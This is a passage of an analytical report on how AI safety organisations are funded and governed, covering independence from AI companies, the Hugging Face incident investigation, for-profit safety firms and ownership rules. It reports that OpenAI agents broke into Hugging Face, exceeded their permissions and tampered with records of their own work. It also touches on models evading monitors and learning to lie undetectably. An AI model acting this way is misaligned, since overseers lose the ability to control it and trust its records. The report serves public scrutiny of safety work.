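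| Redwood Research | No stated rule | Advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic | No stated rule; accepted OpenAI's redactions in the Hugging Face investigation |
| FAR.AI | Market rates, up to 10% of its yearly revenue | May test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements | Keeps the right to publish anything that isn't confidential |

METR's rule on donations has become stricter. Barnes earlier wrote that METR would accept money from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. A rule against taking employees' money excludes many of the people who care most about AI safety and can afford to donate.

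Apollo and FAR.AI defend taking payment from AI companies by arguing that rich companies should pay for testing rather than have charities subsidise it. This is a fair point, since donors who fund tests of OpenAI's model save OpenAI the expense. Apollo, which said in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, bars staff from working on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. But it has published no limit on how much of its income may come from one client, which, judging by Gujarat, is the more important question.

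FAR.AI limits AI company money to 10% of its yearly revenue. If that revenue were $20 million, it could lose every AI company as a client and still have at least $18 million. FAR.AI can afford this limit because it has donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. It also lists the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies partly funded. Apollo received a grant from that fund too, although Apollo's rules exclude separate grants from companies it tests. A pooled grant arguably falls outside those rules because no single company made it.

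The rules on publication matter at least as much. FAR.AI acknowledges that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models. It refuses to sign anything that would stop it commenting freely on publicly available models. It will delay publication for safety reasons, such as an unfixed security flaw, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

METR accepts no fees from AI companies but still depends on them for access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without permission, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

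The companies had no right to approve the published report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But each could leave the project silently until it had approved the release of its private information. The companies could also have private details removed, and METR disclosed a removal only when it thought the details mattered to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relationships affected the study's design and some of its judgements. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

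One reader of the summary commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure seems the most serious of these concessions. If a company with alarming results had withdrawn, the public would have seen a report on three companies and had no reason to suspect a fourth. All four stayed, and METR deserves credit for publishing the terms.

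These groups depend on the companies for access but have still criticised them. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, using private material that the company supplied, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought that a survey of how people at Anthropic used its model had too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Redwood advises Google DeepMind and has publicly questioned how the company trains its models. These cases are good evidence that criticism is possible, but they don't show how much criticism the groups considered and left out.

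### Who controlled the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, took part as a contractor to METR.

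OpenAI paid the investigators no fee but gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. METR relies mainly on donations, including money from the Audacious Project (which gathers large gifts for ambitious charities), the Astralis Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and it also receives some government money. Redwood had depended mostly on Coefficient Giving. Donors had therefore paid for much of the staff and expertise that OpenAI needed in a crisis.

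OpenAI controlled the investigators' access and chose the dates that the investigation would cover. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. The questions did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved.

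The investigation began as a two-day visit, with about 285 records of agents' work that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps and asked for more data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. In total, they received about 1,300 records and spent six days on the premises. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

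OpenAI also controlled much of what the investigators could publish. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. A private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they stated that it had not.

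Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. It is hard to read the report as a favour to OpenAI, because it contains plenty that a company would rather not have published, including the large number of agents that took part and their attempts to tamper with the records of their own work.

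The agreed questions probably limited the investigation more than the redactions did. The investigators could establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it. METR has called for broader investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would trace the behaviour to particular stages of training and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause, and METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. More donations would pay for the extra time, but OpenAI would still have to give investigators access to its training records.

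The free computing also made the work depend on an OpenAI model. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to interpret the behavior of the agents it was studying charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Donors could have bought computing from another supplier, but OpenAI would still have had to agree to let a rival's model read its confidential records.

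Some critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for inviting scrutiny. They proposed that the law compel companies to admit investigators after a serious incident, as it does after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set a good precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for their openness. A legal duty would remove investigators' fear of not being invited back, but staff who volunteer information to visiting researchers may say much less to an official inquiry with lawyers present.

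## Whether AI safety work should be done by for-profit companies

In January 2026 Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation and began building a product. At the same time its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published a personal essay urging more safety researchers to consider whether their work could support a company. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and helps people start such companies, has made a similar case with fewer reservations. Both have a stake in the answer, though Hobbhahn is unusually frank in his essay about how the plan could go wrong.

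The case for doing AI safety work in for-profit companies has five premises: researchers can sell some safety tools at a profit; work on today's AI systems carries over to much more powerful ones; customers give quicker feedback than donors; capital markets supply more money, faster; and if safety-minded people stay out of the market, purely commercial firms will do the work instead, and less well.

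### What buyers pay for

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn (2026) defines an AGI safety product as one that makes AGI meaningfully safer and also earns a profit. He uses "AGI" for AI systems that can run research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He thinks tools for testing models, monitoring agents, securing computers and inspecting models' internal workings could all qualify. He argues that people will need ways to control AI as it takes over more of the economy, and suggests that the market might resemble IT security, which he puts at 5–10% of the IT market. He accepts that it could be much smaller if alignment turns out to be easy.

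BlueDot adds that selling a product changes whom researchers have to convince. An executive who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe may still pay for a tool that stops AI agents from deleting the company's data. Once companies can buy a safety measure, governments can also require it.

One objection to for-profit safety work is that customers are mainly buying reliability. A company that uses AI agents loses money when an agent leaks a password, so it will pay to prevent that. If a future AI system escaped human control, most of the harm would fall on other people. The company would capture little of the benefit of preventing it, which economists call a problem of appropriability, so it will pay very little to reduce that risk. Sellers will improve what customers notice, and customers may never notice whether a tool would catch an AI system that was trying to avoid detection.

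Safety tools may also speed up the use of AI. A bank that hesitates to let AI agents access its accounts may go ahead once it can monitor them. Apollo Research markets its monitoring tool, Watcher, to such customers. *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), which introduced the tool, describes companies forced into "a trade-off between productivity and safety" and presents Watcher as a way to avoid it. Critics worry that unreliability is one of the few things slowing AI down, and that removing it makes building powerful models more profitable.

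Hobbhahn replied that monitors will probably make commercial AI more useful, but are unlikely to advance the most capable models, because AI companies already employ hundreds of people to do that full-time. This addresses the worry about speeding up technical progress better than the worry about increasing AI companies' revenue, since customers who trust their agents will buy more of them. One start-up surely has a tiny effect on that revenue, but its effect on safety may be tiny too, so the fact that the harm is small doesn't show that the company does more good than harm.

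### Why everything depends on the carry-over

Hobbhahn calls the premise that today's work carries over "very load-bearing". He expects the first AGI to be a scaled-up version of current systems, with the same kind of neural network and much more training on long tasks. If so, developers could adapt today's testing tools faster than they could build new ones. Monitors might still work even if future models reason in a form people can't read, because agents would still have to write code and send commands to other programs.

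He also argues that some everyday problems resemble the dangerous ones. The access controls that stop a thief from copying a company's files would also restrict an AI system with aims of its own. A good method for reading a model's internal workings could help customers find ordinary mistakes and researchers find deception.

Whether a nonprofit would do more useful safety work as a company can depend on how much of the product work also helps with future systems. Suppose a nonprofit has 20 researchers, all studying dangerous future systems. If it becomes a company, it can grow to 100 people, but only 10 will stay on that research and 90 will work on the product. If a share t of the product work also helps with future systems, the company does as much useful work as 10 + 90t researchers. That exceeds the nonprofit's 20 if t is more than one-ninth, or about 11%. The company does nearly three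 times as much as the nonprofit if t is 50%, and half as much if t is zero.

The 11% threshold is encouraging for supporters of companies, because a company can waste most of its effort and still come out ahead. But t must include any harm the product does. If the product speeds up risky uses of AI enough to bring t down to −10%, the 90 product staff cancel out nearly all the work of the 10 researchers, and further growth makes things worse.

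Feedback makes the product better, and capital pays for more people to build it, but neither helps with future systems unless some of the work carries over to them. Hobbhahn likewise concludes that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on progress in theory, such as agent foundations, should reject his case for for-profit safety work. He would keep theory and most policy work in nonprofits, because investors would push such groups towards something easier to sell. Some useful research could cover its costs as a small consultancy but would never grow enough to interest a venture fund.

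The evidence is mixed on whether safety work on current models carries over to later ones. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) makes tests of current models a second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo also predicts that misbehaviour will get harder to detect as models become better at recognising when someone is watching. Those remarks concern research on scheming, and Apollo still hopes its monitors will carry over. But a monitor trained on clumsy failures faces the same difficulty if later failures are subtler.

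Some of the behaviour that researchers used to worry about in theory is now an ordinary security problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exceeded their permissions, worked together and tampered with records of what they had done. A company could want protection from all of that without having a view about the distant future. The incident makes it more plausible that a product for ordinary customers could help with extreme risks, though it can't show how well today's products would handle a more capable system.

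A more direct test would be to build a monitor using failures from one generation of models, leave it unchanged, and measure how many failures it catches in the next generation. Companies that sell monitors are well placed to do this, but they have a commercial reason not to publish a bad result. In January 2026, Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most promising AGI safety product, but acknowledged nobody had verified this in practice.

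### Feedback from people who want something else

A company depends on sales, so it learns sooner than a nonprofit whether anyone wants its work. BlueDot's essay adds that other people learn from a company's bankruptcy but often don't notice when a nonprofit fails.

Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, thinks customer feedback is mostly about the wrong question. She argues that donors distort a nonprofit's aims slightly, while customers distort a company's aims massively. A founder who wants a grant has to follow the donor's judgement about what would improve the world, but the donor at least wants to improve it. Customers want their own problems solved now, so a company that learns quickly from them may go faster in the wrong direction. Woods therefore advises founders to try a nonprofit first, and to consider a company if the few donors who could fund them have refused.

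She is probably right about the average case, but donors can distort research more than slightly. Research on digital minds lost its main potential donor because one founder lacked conviction. Customers also vary in how closely their interests match those of safety researchers. An AI company that wants to know whether its new model will deceive its operators is asking much the same question as a safety researcher, while a shop that wants its coding agent to stop breaking the website has a different concern.

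Ordinary customers can still teach researchers something useful for preventing catastrophes. If a monitor raises so many false alarms that engineers turn it off, it won't catch anything, however well it did in the laboratory. Sales are a good way to find out whether people will put up with a safety tool, but they provide little evidence of whether it would work against an AI system that was trying to defeat it.

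### More money, sooner

Hobbhahn expects that safety groups could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for largely automated research in 2026 or 2027. He thinks investors would supply this money faster than donors. BlueDot's essay estimates that venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025, and mentions a start-up that raised $180 million in one round, about as much as some of the largest safety donors gave in a year.

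Donors have since weakened this premise. Coefficient Giving's grant for Resolution is in the same range, and Coefficient approved the money for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in under two weeks. Researchers Coefficient trusts can now get a lot of money quickly without investors. The premise still holds for people the main donors don't know or don't believe in. Companies can also offer staff a share in future profits, which matters when safety researchers could earn far more at a large AI company.

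Money from investors can also add to the total funding for safety work. When a nonprofit takes $5 million from a safety donor, that donor has $5 million less for other safety projects, whereas an ordinary venture fund that invests $5 million in a safety company might otherwise have put it into a business unrelated to safety. This advantage depends on the investors being ones who wouldn't otherwise fund safety. Apollo's investors include Macroscopic, which also makes large grants for AI safety, and Juniper Ventures, which specialises in safety companies, so some of their money might have gone to safety anyway.

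### Would purely commercial firms do worse?

Hobbhahn gives several reasons for idealists to work on safety tools even if the tools are profitable, rather than leaving them to businesspeople and doing what nobody will pay for. The market might take years to appear by itself. The people who best understand the risks mostly work at nonprofits or AI companies, and a newcomer could not easily replace their experience. A catastrophe also has to be prevented before it first happens, so a company that waits for customers to complain will start too late.

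A safety-minded founder faces the same commercial pressures as any other founder. Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways" and gives believable examples. AI companies that buy safety tests may pay more for tests of what a model can do, or for environments for training it. A monitor that detects dangerous behaviour may sell better as a tool for improving performance. A start-up may find too few AI companies to sustain it and turn to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with advanced AI.

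Each step toward commercial work is easy to defend, since more revenue could pay for more safety research, and building any monitor might teach the team to build a better safety monitor. Hobbhahn accepts that such arguments are sometimes true and lists his own motivated reasoning as a concern. Before Apollo's change, he had also warned that profit is a more tangible incentive than safety and that it shapes who joins. Some investors are interested only in the product, and some employees only want to ship software. After a few years of such hiring, a founder who wants to change course may find that few colleagues agree.

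Critics often cite OpenAI and Anthropic as safety-minded organisations that ended up speeding up AI development, but two famous cases are weak evidence of how often smaller safety companies drift away from safety. Six more recent ventures provide somewhat better evidence.

### Apollo before and after

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes an organisation that was doing well but short of money. It had published evidence that several leading models could scheme when given a goal and a suitable opportunity, and had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. But its funding from donors and from contracts with governments and AI companies had left it with about nine months of spending in reserve. Its leaders spent so much time on fundraising that their technical work and management suffered, and they described their salaries as uncompetitive. They were still looking for a donor who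 would commit at least a million dollars a year.

In announcing the change, Apollo Research (2026) said it could not meet demand for its work at the necessary scale as a nonprofit. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, which attracted more offers than Apollo accepted. Apollo has not published the amount it raised. It set up a separate product team and said its research would continue to grow, with donors still paying for some of the research and governance work. It also added directors with a special duty to its mission.

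Until then Apollo had worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds donations for a younger project. Donors had therefore paid for methods and software that a company now wanted to use for profit. Apollo hired an outside firm to value this intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Without a payment, the donors would have subsidised the shareholders, which the rule against distributing a nonprofit's profits is meant to prevent.

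The purchase was a reasonable safeguard, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing the price. Early research tools are hard to value, and Apollo's most valuable assets were probably its staff and reputation, which a company can't buy from a charity the way it can buy tools. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might convert, so its donors had some warning. As of January 2026, Apollo had promised to spend the nonprofit's remaining money on its mission but had not otherwise decided the nonprofit's future.

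Apollo has kept publishing research since the change. In 2026 it studied how training can teach models to please their graders, tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to supervise coding agents, and described ways that automated AI research could lead to a loss of control. It also tested new models before release. Apollo says it had three days with a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

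Apollo did drop one earlier line of work, interpretability. In 2024 it wanted to become a centre for interpretability research outside the large AI companies, because it thought most research in the field followed those companies' directions. Its May 2026 update lists teams for scheming, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. Investors can't be the reason, because Apollo was funded by donors and had no investors when it gave up this work. Lee Sharkey, who had led it, moved in 2025 to Goodfire, a company funded by venture capital, and continued developing his method there.

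Watcher blocks or corrects coding agents as they work and lets customers search records of past failures. The May update compares it to the software companies use to manage and protect their laptops. According to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) each month for growing technology firms and multinational companies. Apollo has not published its revenue or a full list of customers.

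This looks a little like Hobbhahn's third example, in which a start-up turns from AI companies to ordinary businesses. But Apollo is following the plan it announced in January, which was to start with the most advanced users of agents and then sell more widely. Whether the plan is good depends on how much of what Apollo learns from these customers helps with more dangerous systems.

Investors don't seem to have made Apollo timid. On November 16, 2026, it announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. It soon used that right, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". A company that cared only about keeping an important partner would have been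 quieter. Still, less than a year has passed since the conversion, and the pressures Hobbhahn described would take longer to build up.

### Luthien and the order of decisions

Luthien, a much smaller group working on coding agents, also changed from a nonprofit to a PBC in 2026. It gives speed and the growing use of coding agents as its reasons. Grants arrived too slowly for a fast-moving market, and the American tax authorities had still not confirmed that donations to Luthien were tax-deductible. It had also joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up programme that ran from January to April and required its members to be for-profit companies.

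None of this has much to do with whether customers make safety work better. A faster tax office and quicker grants would have removed two of Luthien's reasons for becoming a for-profit company. Luthien discussed existing grants with each supporter, and it had no intellectual property to buy because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the company. It named no customers and gave no investment figure, so it is too early to compare its results before and after the change.

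Luthien's case also shows a practical problem with one of Hobbhahn's proposals. He wants funders to pay for about six months of exploration, after which the money would become either a donation or an investment, depending on what the founders had learned. He mentions Seldon Lab as one of a few programmes that come close, but Luthien had to choose to be a company before it could take part. A group that has already formed a company will probably look harder for something to sell.

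### Two security firms and their customers

Apex Security, a more ordinary business than Apollo, is backed by the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Its product lets a company see how its staff use AI, set rules for that use, and detect attacks by monitoring what goes into and out of the models. This overlaps a good deal with Apollo's product, Watcher. Customers who want basic oversight of their AI tools would therefore have it without Apollo, so Watcher's added benefit is whatever else it detects. In a recruitment post, Apollo says that Watcher also addresses deception and attempts to escape oversight, which many security products do not cover.

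Irregular is a security company that tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks and develops defences for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its tests. In September 2025 it raised $80 million from investors led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint. It has also published research, including a method for scoring how difficult a hacking task is. Sequoia praises the founders' expertise in AI and security and reports that customers are impressed by their speed, but as an investor it has a financial interest in promoting the company.

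Irregular studies the most advanced models because the companies that build them are its customers. Apex's customers are ordinary businesses, so its work is about how people use AI at the office. In this small sample, a company's customers seem to predict its research at least as well as its founders' motives do. A safety company that sells to AI companies stays close to the most dangerous systems, but it has few potential customers, and losing one could be disastrous. Selling to thousands of ordinary businesses would make it more independent but pull its research away from those systems.

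### Goodfire

Goodfire has been a public benefit corporation since it was founded. It raised $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025, when Anthropic was among the investors. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The total of $207 million is more than Coefficient gave Resolution, and it pays for research that many donors consider valuable.

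Goodfire develops tools that let customers see what happens inside AI models and change how the models behave. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* reports that the company's move towards using these interpretability tools during training has divided safety researchers. Suppose a tool finds a pattern that appears whenever a model lies, and developers train the model until the pattern disappears. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to lie in a way the tool doesn't detect. Developers could then no longer use the tool as an independent check.

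Goodfire hopes that understanding models will let people design them more carefully, which could make them safer than training by trial and error would. Goodfire may be right, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer this approach. Many customers would pay more for a tool that improves their model than for one that only reports what is wrong with it. An interpretability group with no product would find it easier to be cautious.

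In 2026 OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while their staff rushed to understand why OpenAI's agents had broken into other systems. This is good evidence that AI companies see interpretability as useful, and that what they will pay for it can rise quickly after a serious incident. A sale at $5 billion would have given investors in Goodfire's last round about four times their money within the year.

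Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, leaves readers to judge its motives. The founders may have wanted to keep their tools available to everyone, or they may have expected a higher price later. Goodfire then agreed to work inside OpenAI, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and repair training, an arrangement that looked to Mowshowitz much like contract work. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but the public will learn less from the work than from an assessment written for outsiders.

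### Mechanize

Donors can also fund the early careers of people who later start a very different kind of company. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, which depended largely on funding from Coefficient Giving, to found Mechanize. Their stated goal was to automate all work in the economy. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI companies can train and test agents. Its investors included the technology executives Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison.

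Many people in AI safety were angry. They had supported Epoch because they wanted the world to understand AI progress and prepare for it, and now some of its best-known researchers were trying to speed it up. Training environments are also among the products Hobbhahn fears could draw safety companies away from their purpose. The founders of Mechanize disagreed about that purpose, arguing that full automation would make people enormously richer and would happen eventually, whatever any one group did.

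Unlike Apollo, Mechanize is not a converted charity, and Epoch continued as a nonprofit. Nonprofit status restricts where profits go but leaves staff free to change their minds. A nonprofit can demand payment for its software, but it can't stop its staff from taking what they have learned to another employer, and few good researchers would join one that tried.

Donors probably lost less than the anger suggested. Besiroglu and his colleagues could have joined an AI company instead, and other firms already sold training environments. Coefficient evidently still thought Epoch was worth supporting, since Epoch received one of its largest grants in 2026. People also move the other way. Nick Cammarata, whose work interested Sam Altman during the talks with Goodfire, had left OpenAI before joining Goodfire. Donors would have to count both kinds of move to judge fieldbuilding fairly.

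### A charity that paid a drug company

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation is a well-known example of a charity paying a company to do what researchers alone could not. Only about 30,000 Americans had cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus, so most drug companies considered the market too small. In 2000 the foundation agreed to pay the company Aurora Biosciences tens of millions of dollars to search for drugs that would correct the underlying defect. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora the following year and continued the programme with the foundation's support, which eventually reached about $150 million. In return, the foundation would receive royalties (a share of sales) if a drug succeeded.

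In January 2012 American regulators approved the first such drug, Kalydeco. It worked very well, but at first only for the roughly 4% of patients with a particular mutation. In 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion, about 22 times what it had invested, and promised to spend the money on further research and care. Vertex's later drug Trikafta, approved in 2019, can help about 90% of patients. A traditional research grant could not have produced that return, and university laboratories could hardly have tested thousands of compounds, run the trials and manufactured the drug alone.

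Vertex charged $294,000 a year for Kalydeco. Some doctors and researchers who had worked on the disease protested, pointing out that charity had funded much of the risky early research. The foundation said it did not control the price, and Vertex argued that the revenue would fund better drugs. Both statements were true, but the royalty also gave the foundation a financial interest in high sales while it was supposed to represent patients. Price remained a problem after the foundation sold its royalties. England's health service and Vertex argued for years over the price of another Vertex drug, Orkambi, before reaching a deal in 2019.

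Supporters of safety companies can fairly point to the drugs. A charity's money persuaded a company to do something valuable that it would probably not have done alone, and patients lived longer as a result. But Hobbhahn's case depends on the premise that a company that satisfies its customers will also do what its donors want, and the foundation never had to worry about that. Patients wanted a drug that worked, and regulators could measure whether their lungs improved. The argument was over who could afford it. A company that sells monitors can satisfy every customer and still fail at what its donors care about most.

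The foundation could have asked Vertex to limit the drug's price before the research succeeded, when Vertex still needed its money. Vertex might have agreed, or it might have turned the money down. A donor who backs a young safety company could similarly ask it to give outside researchers free use of its tools, or to publish the failures that its monitors miss. Once its product sells well, the company can raise money from investors who don't set these conditions.

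## Whether ownership rules can protect a mission from investors

A donor's conditions bind a young company only while the contract containing them is in force. Founders who want longer-lasting protection can write their purpose into the company's ownership rules, which set who chooses the directors and how much profit investors may take. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this, and both have changed their rules as they needed more money.

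### A test for mission drift

Critics accuse both companies of mission drift, a gradual shift from an organisation's stated purpose toward whatever keeps it funded. The accusation is hard to assess in general terms because any organisation will change over ten years. A critic can make it testable by naming the purpose, a decision that departed from it, and the pressure a funder applied, then asking whether the organisation would have made the same decision without that pressure.

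Suppose a nonprofit promises to publish every safety test it runs. An AI company then becomes its largest client and asks it to keep a bad result private, and the nonprofit agrees. This is mission drift if the nonprofit has always published bad results about companies that don't pay it. But if it had already begun to withhold any client's results that could help criminals, the money may have made no difference.

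Real cases are rarely this clear. The best evidence is usually a similar decision that the same people made before they received the money. The purpose also has to be specific enough for a decision to violate it, and "benefiting humanity" rules out very little.

### What the law allows

Founders have five main devices for protecting a purpose.

| Device | What it does | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
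| PBC status | Directors must weigh the purpose alongside shareholders' interests | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
| Nonprofit control | A charity's board appoints and removes the company's directors | The charity's board and state attorneys general |
| Profit cap | Investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple of what they put in | The parties to the investment contract, usually including whoever receives the excess |
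| Mission trust | Trustees with no financial stake choose some or most of the directors | The trustees, by replacing directors |
| Mission directors | Certain directors owe a special duty to the purpose | Whoever the company's charter names |

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is the weakest of these devices. In Delaware, where most American start-ups register, only shareholders can sue over the duty to balance interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is on a stock exchange. Even then, courts accept almost any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it. Weiss (2026) knows of no Delaware case in which shareholders have brought such a suit, according to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a legal analysis of these devices.

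A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly stopped being one in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. A year later, it was still calling itself a benefit corporation in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

Weiss thinks special legal forms add little to what an ordinary company can do. An ordinary company's directors can already spend money on safety if they can argue that accidents are bad for business, and its charter can give a chosen shareholder a veto over important decisions. He thinks it matters more whose money, computers or skills the company cannot do without.

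He illustrates this with a start-up whose controller cares only about society. Its product would do 5 units of good if released today, or 15 if the company first added a safety feature. The start-up is nearly out of money, and its investor will provide no more unless the company releases the product now. If the company closes, society gets nothing. The controller therefore releases the product without the feature, and society gets 10 fewer units of good because of the investor's threat, even though the controller is sincere. A controller who refused every such bargain would be harder to pressure, but would sometimes destroy a useful company.

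Profit caps are supposed to weaken investors' motive to cut corners, but many investors in AI want something besides profit on their shares. Weiss cites figures showing that deals with corporate investors supplied about 90% of the money that generative AI start-ups raised in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, such as early access to technology. A cap on Microsoft's profit from its OpenAI stake doesn't limit what Microsoft earns by selling computing power to OpenAI.

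A cap can even lead an investor to oppose a safety measure. In another of Weiss's examples, two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million, and one investor's payout is capped at $50 million. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million. The uncapped investor's half would be worth $60 million or $45 million, an average gain of $2.5 million. The capped investor would get $50 million or $45 million, an average loss of $2.5 million, so he has a financial reason to veto a feature that is good for both the company and the public.

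The power of mission directors like Apollo's depends on the charter. One such director on a board of five can usually demand information and object, but his colleagues can outvote him. He has much more power if the charter requires his consent before the company changes its purpose or accepts a buyer. If investors can dismiss him, he will probably save his objections for the worst cases.

### OpenAI's promises and its need for money

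When Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, they said it would be free from any need for financial returns, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says the nonprofit received about $130 million in donations.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million over three years was nearly a quarter of that. Open Philanthropy expected to do more good through its influence on OpenAI than through the money itself, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, the same year Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, became a director.

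OpenAI's growing secrecy, which critics often cite as an example of mission drift, isn't clearly the result of pressure from investors. In January 2016, three years before OpenAI had investors, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told colleagues that it should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that not sharing the science would be fine. OpenAI might well have grown secretive even if it had remained purely a charity. But when it withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety, so commercial pressure probably made it more secretive.

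In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, decided it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and created a company that could sell shares. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, and the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the main investor and had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024.

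OpenAI would not have made this change if it hadn't needed money. Whether the change was mission drift depends on which purpose we judge OpenAI by. It plainly gave up its freedom from having to generate financial returns. But if its purpose was to build advanced AI safely itself, it could argue that the change served that purpose, because no charity would ever raise enough money.

### Five days in November 2023

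On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there, and investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, including Toner, had lost their seats.

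The effect of the pressure is unusually clear because the directors had made the opposite decision less than a week earlier. The board had the same legal powers throughout, but it could not have run the company if all its staff had left, and Microsoft could offer those staff jobs and computers.

It is less clear that OpenAI abandoned its mission. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review concluded the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The episode strongly suggests that staff and investors could overrule the nonprofit, but it is weak evidence that they made it accept a more dangerous product.

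*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that directors who can override investors may harm both the investors and the mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts what followed. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever holdings in protest. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, which the directors had tried to prevent. It later spun off its whole ice cream business.

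Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most worried about safety left. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, and two cases are too few to establish a rule, but both fit Weiss's point about informal power. The ice cream company's directors, for example, could refuse a licence, but Unilever still owned the company.

### What the attorneys general changed

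In 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that it change its structure and remove the cap on their profits within two years. That December OpenAI proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit shares in place of control. AI researchers, former employees and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. The attorneys general could intervene because a charity's property must serve its charitable purpose, and in American states they are mainly responsible for enforcing that rule.

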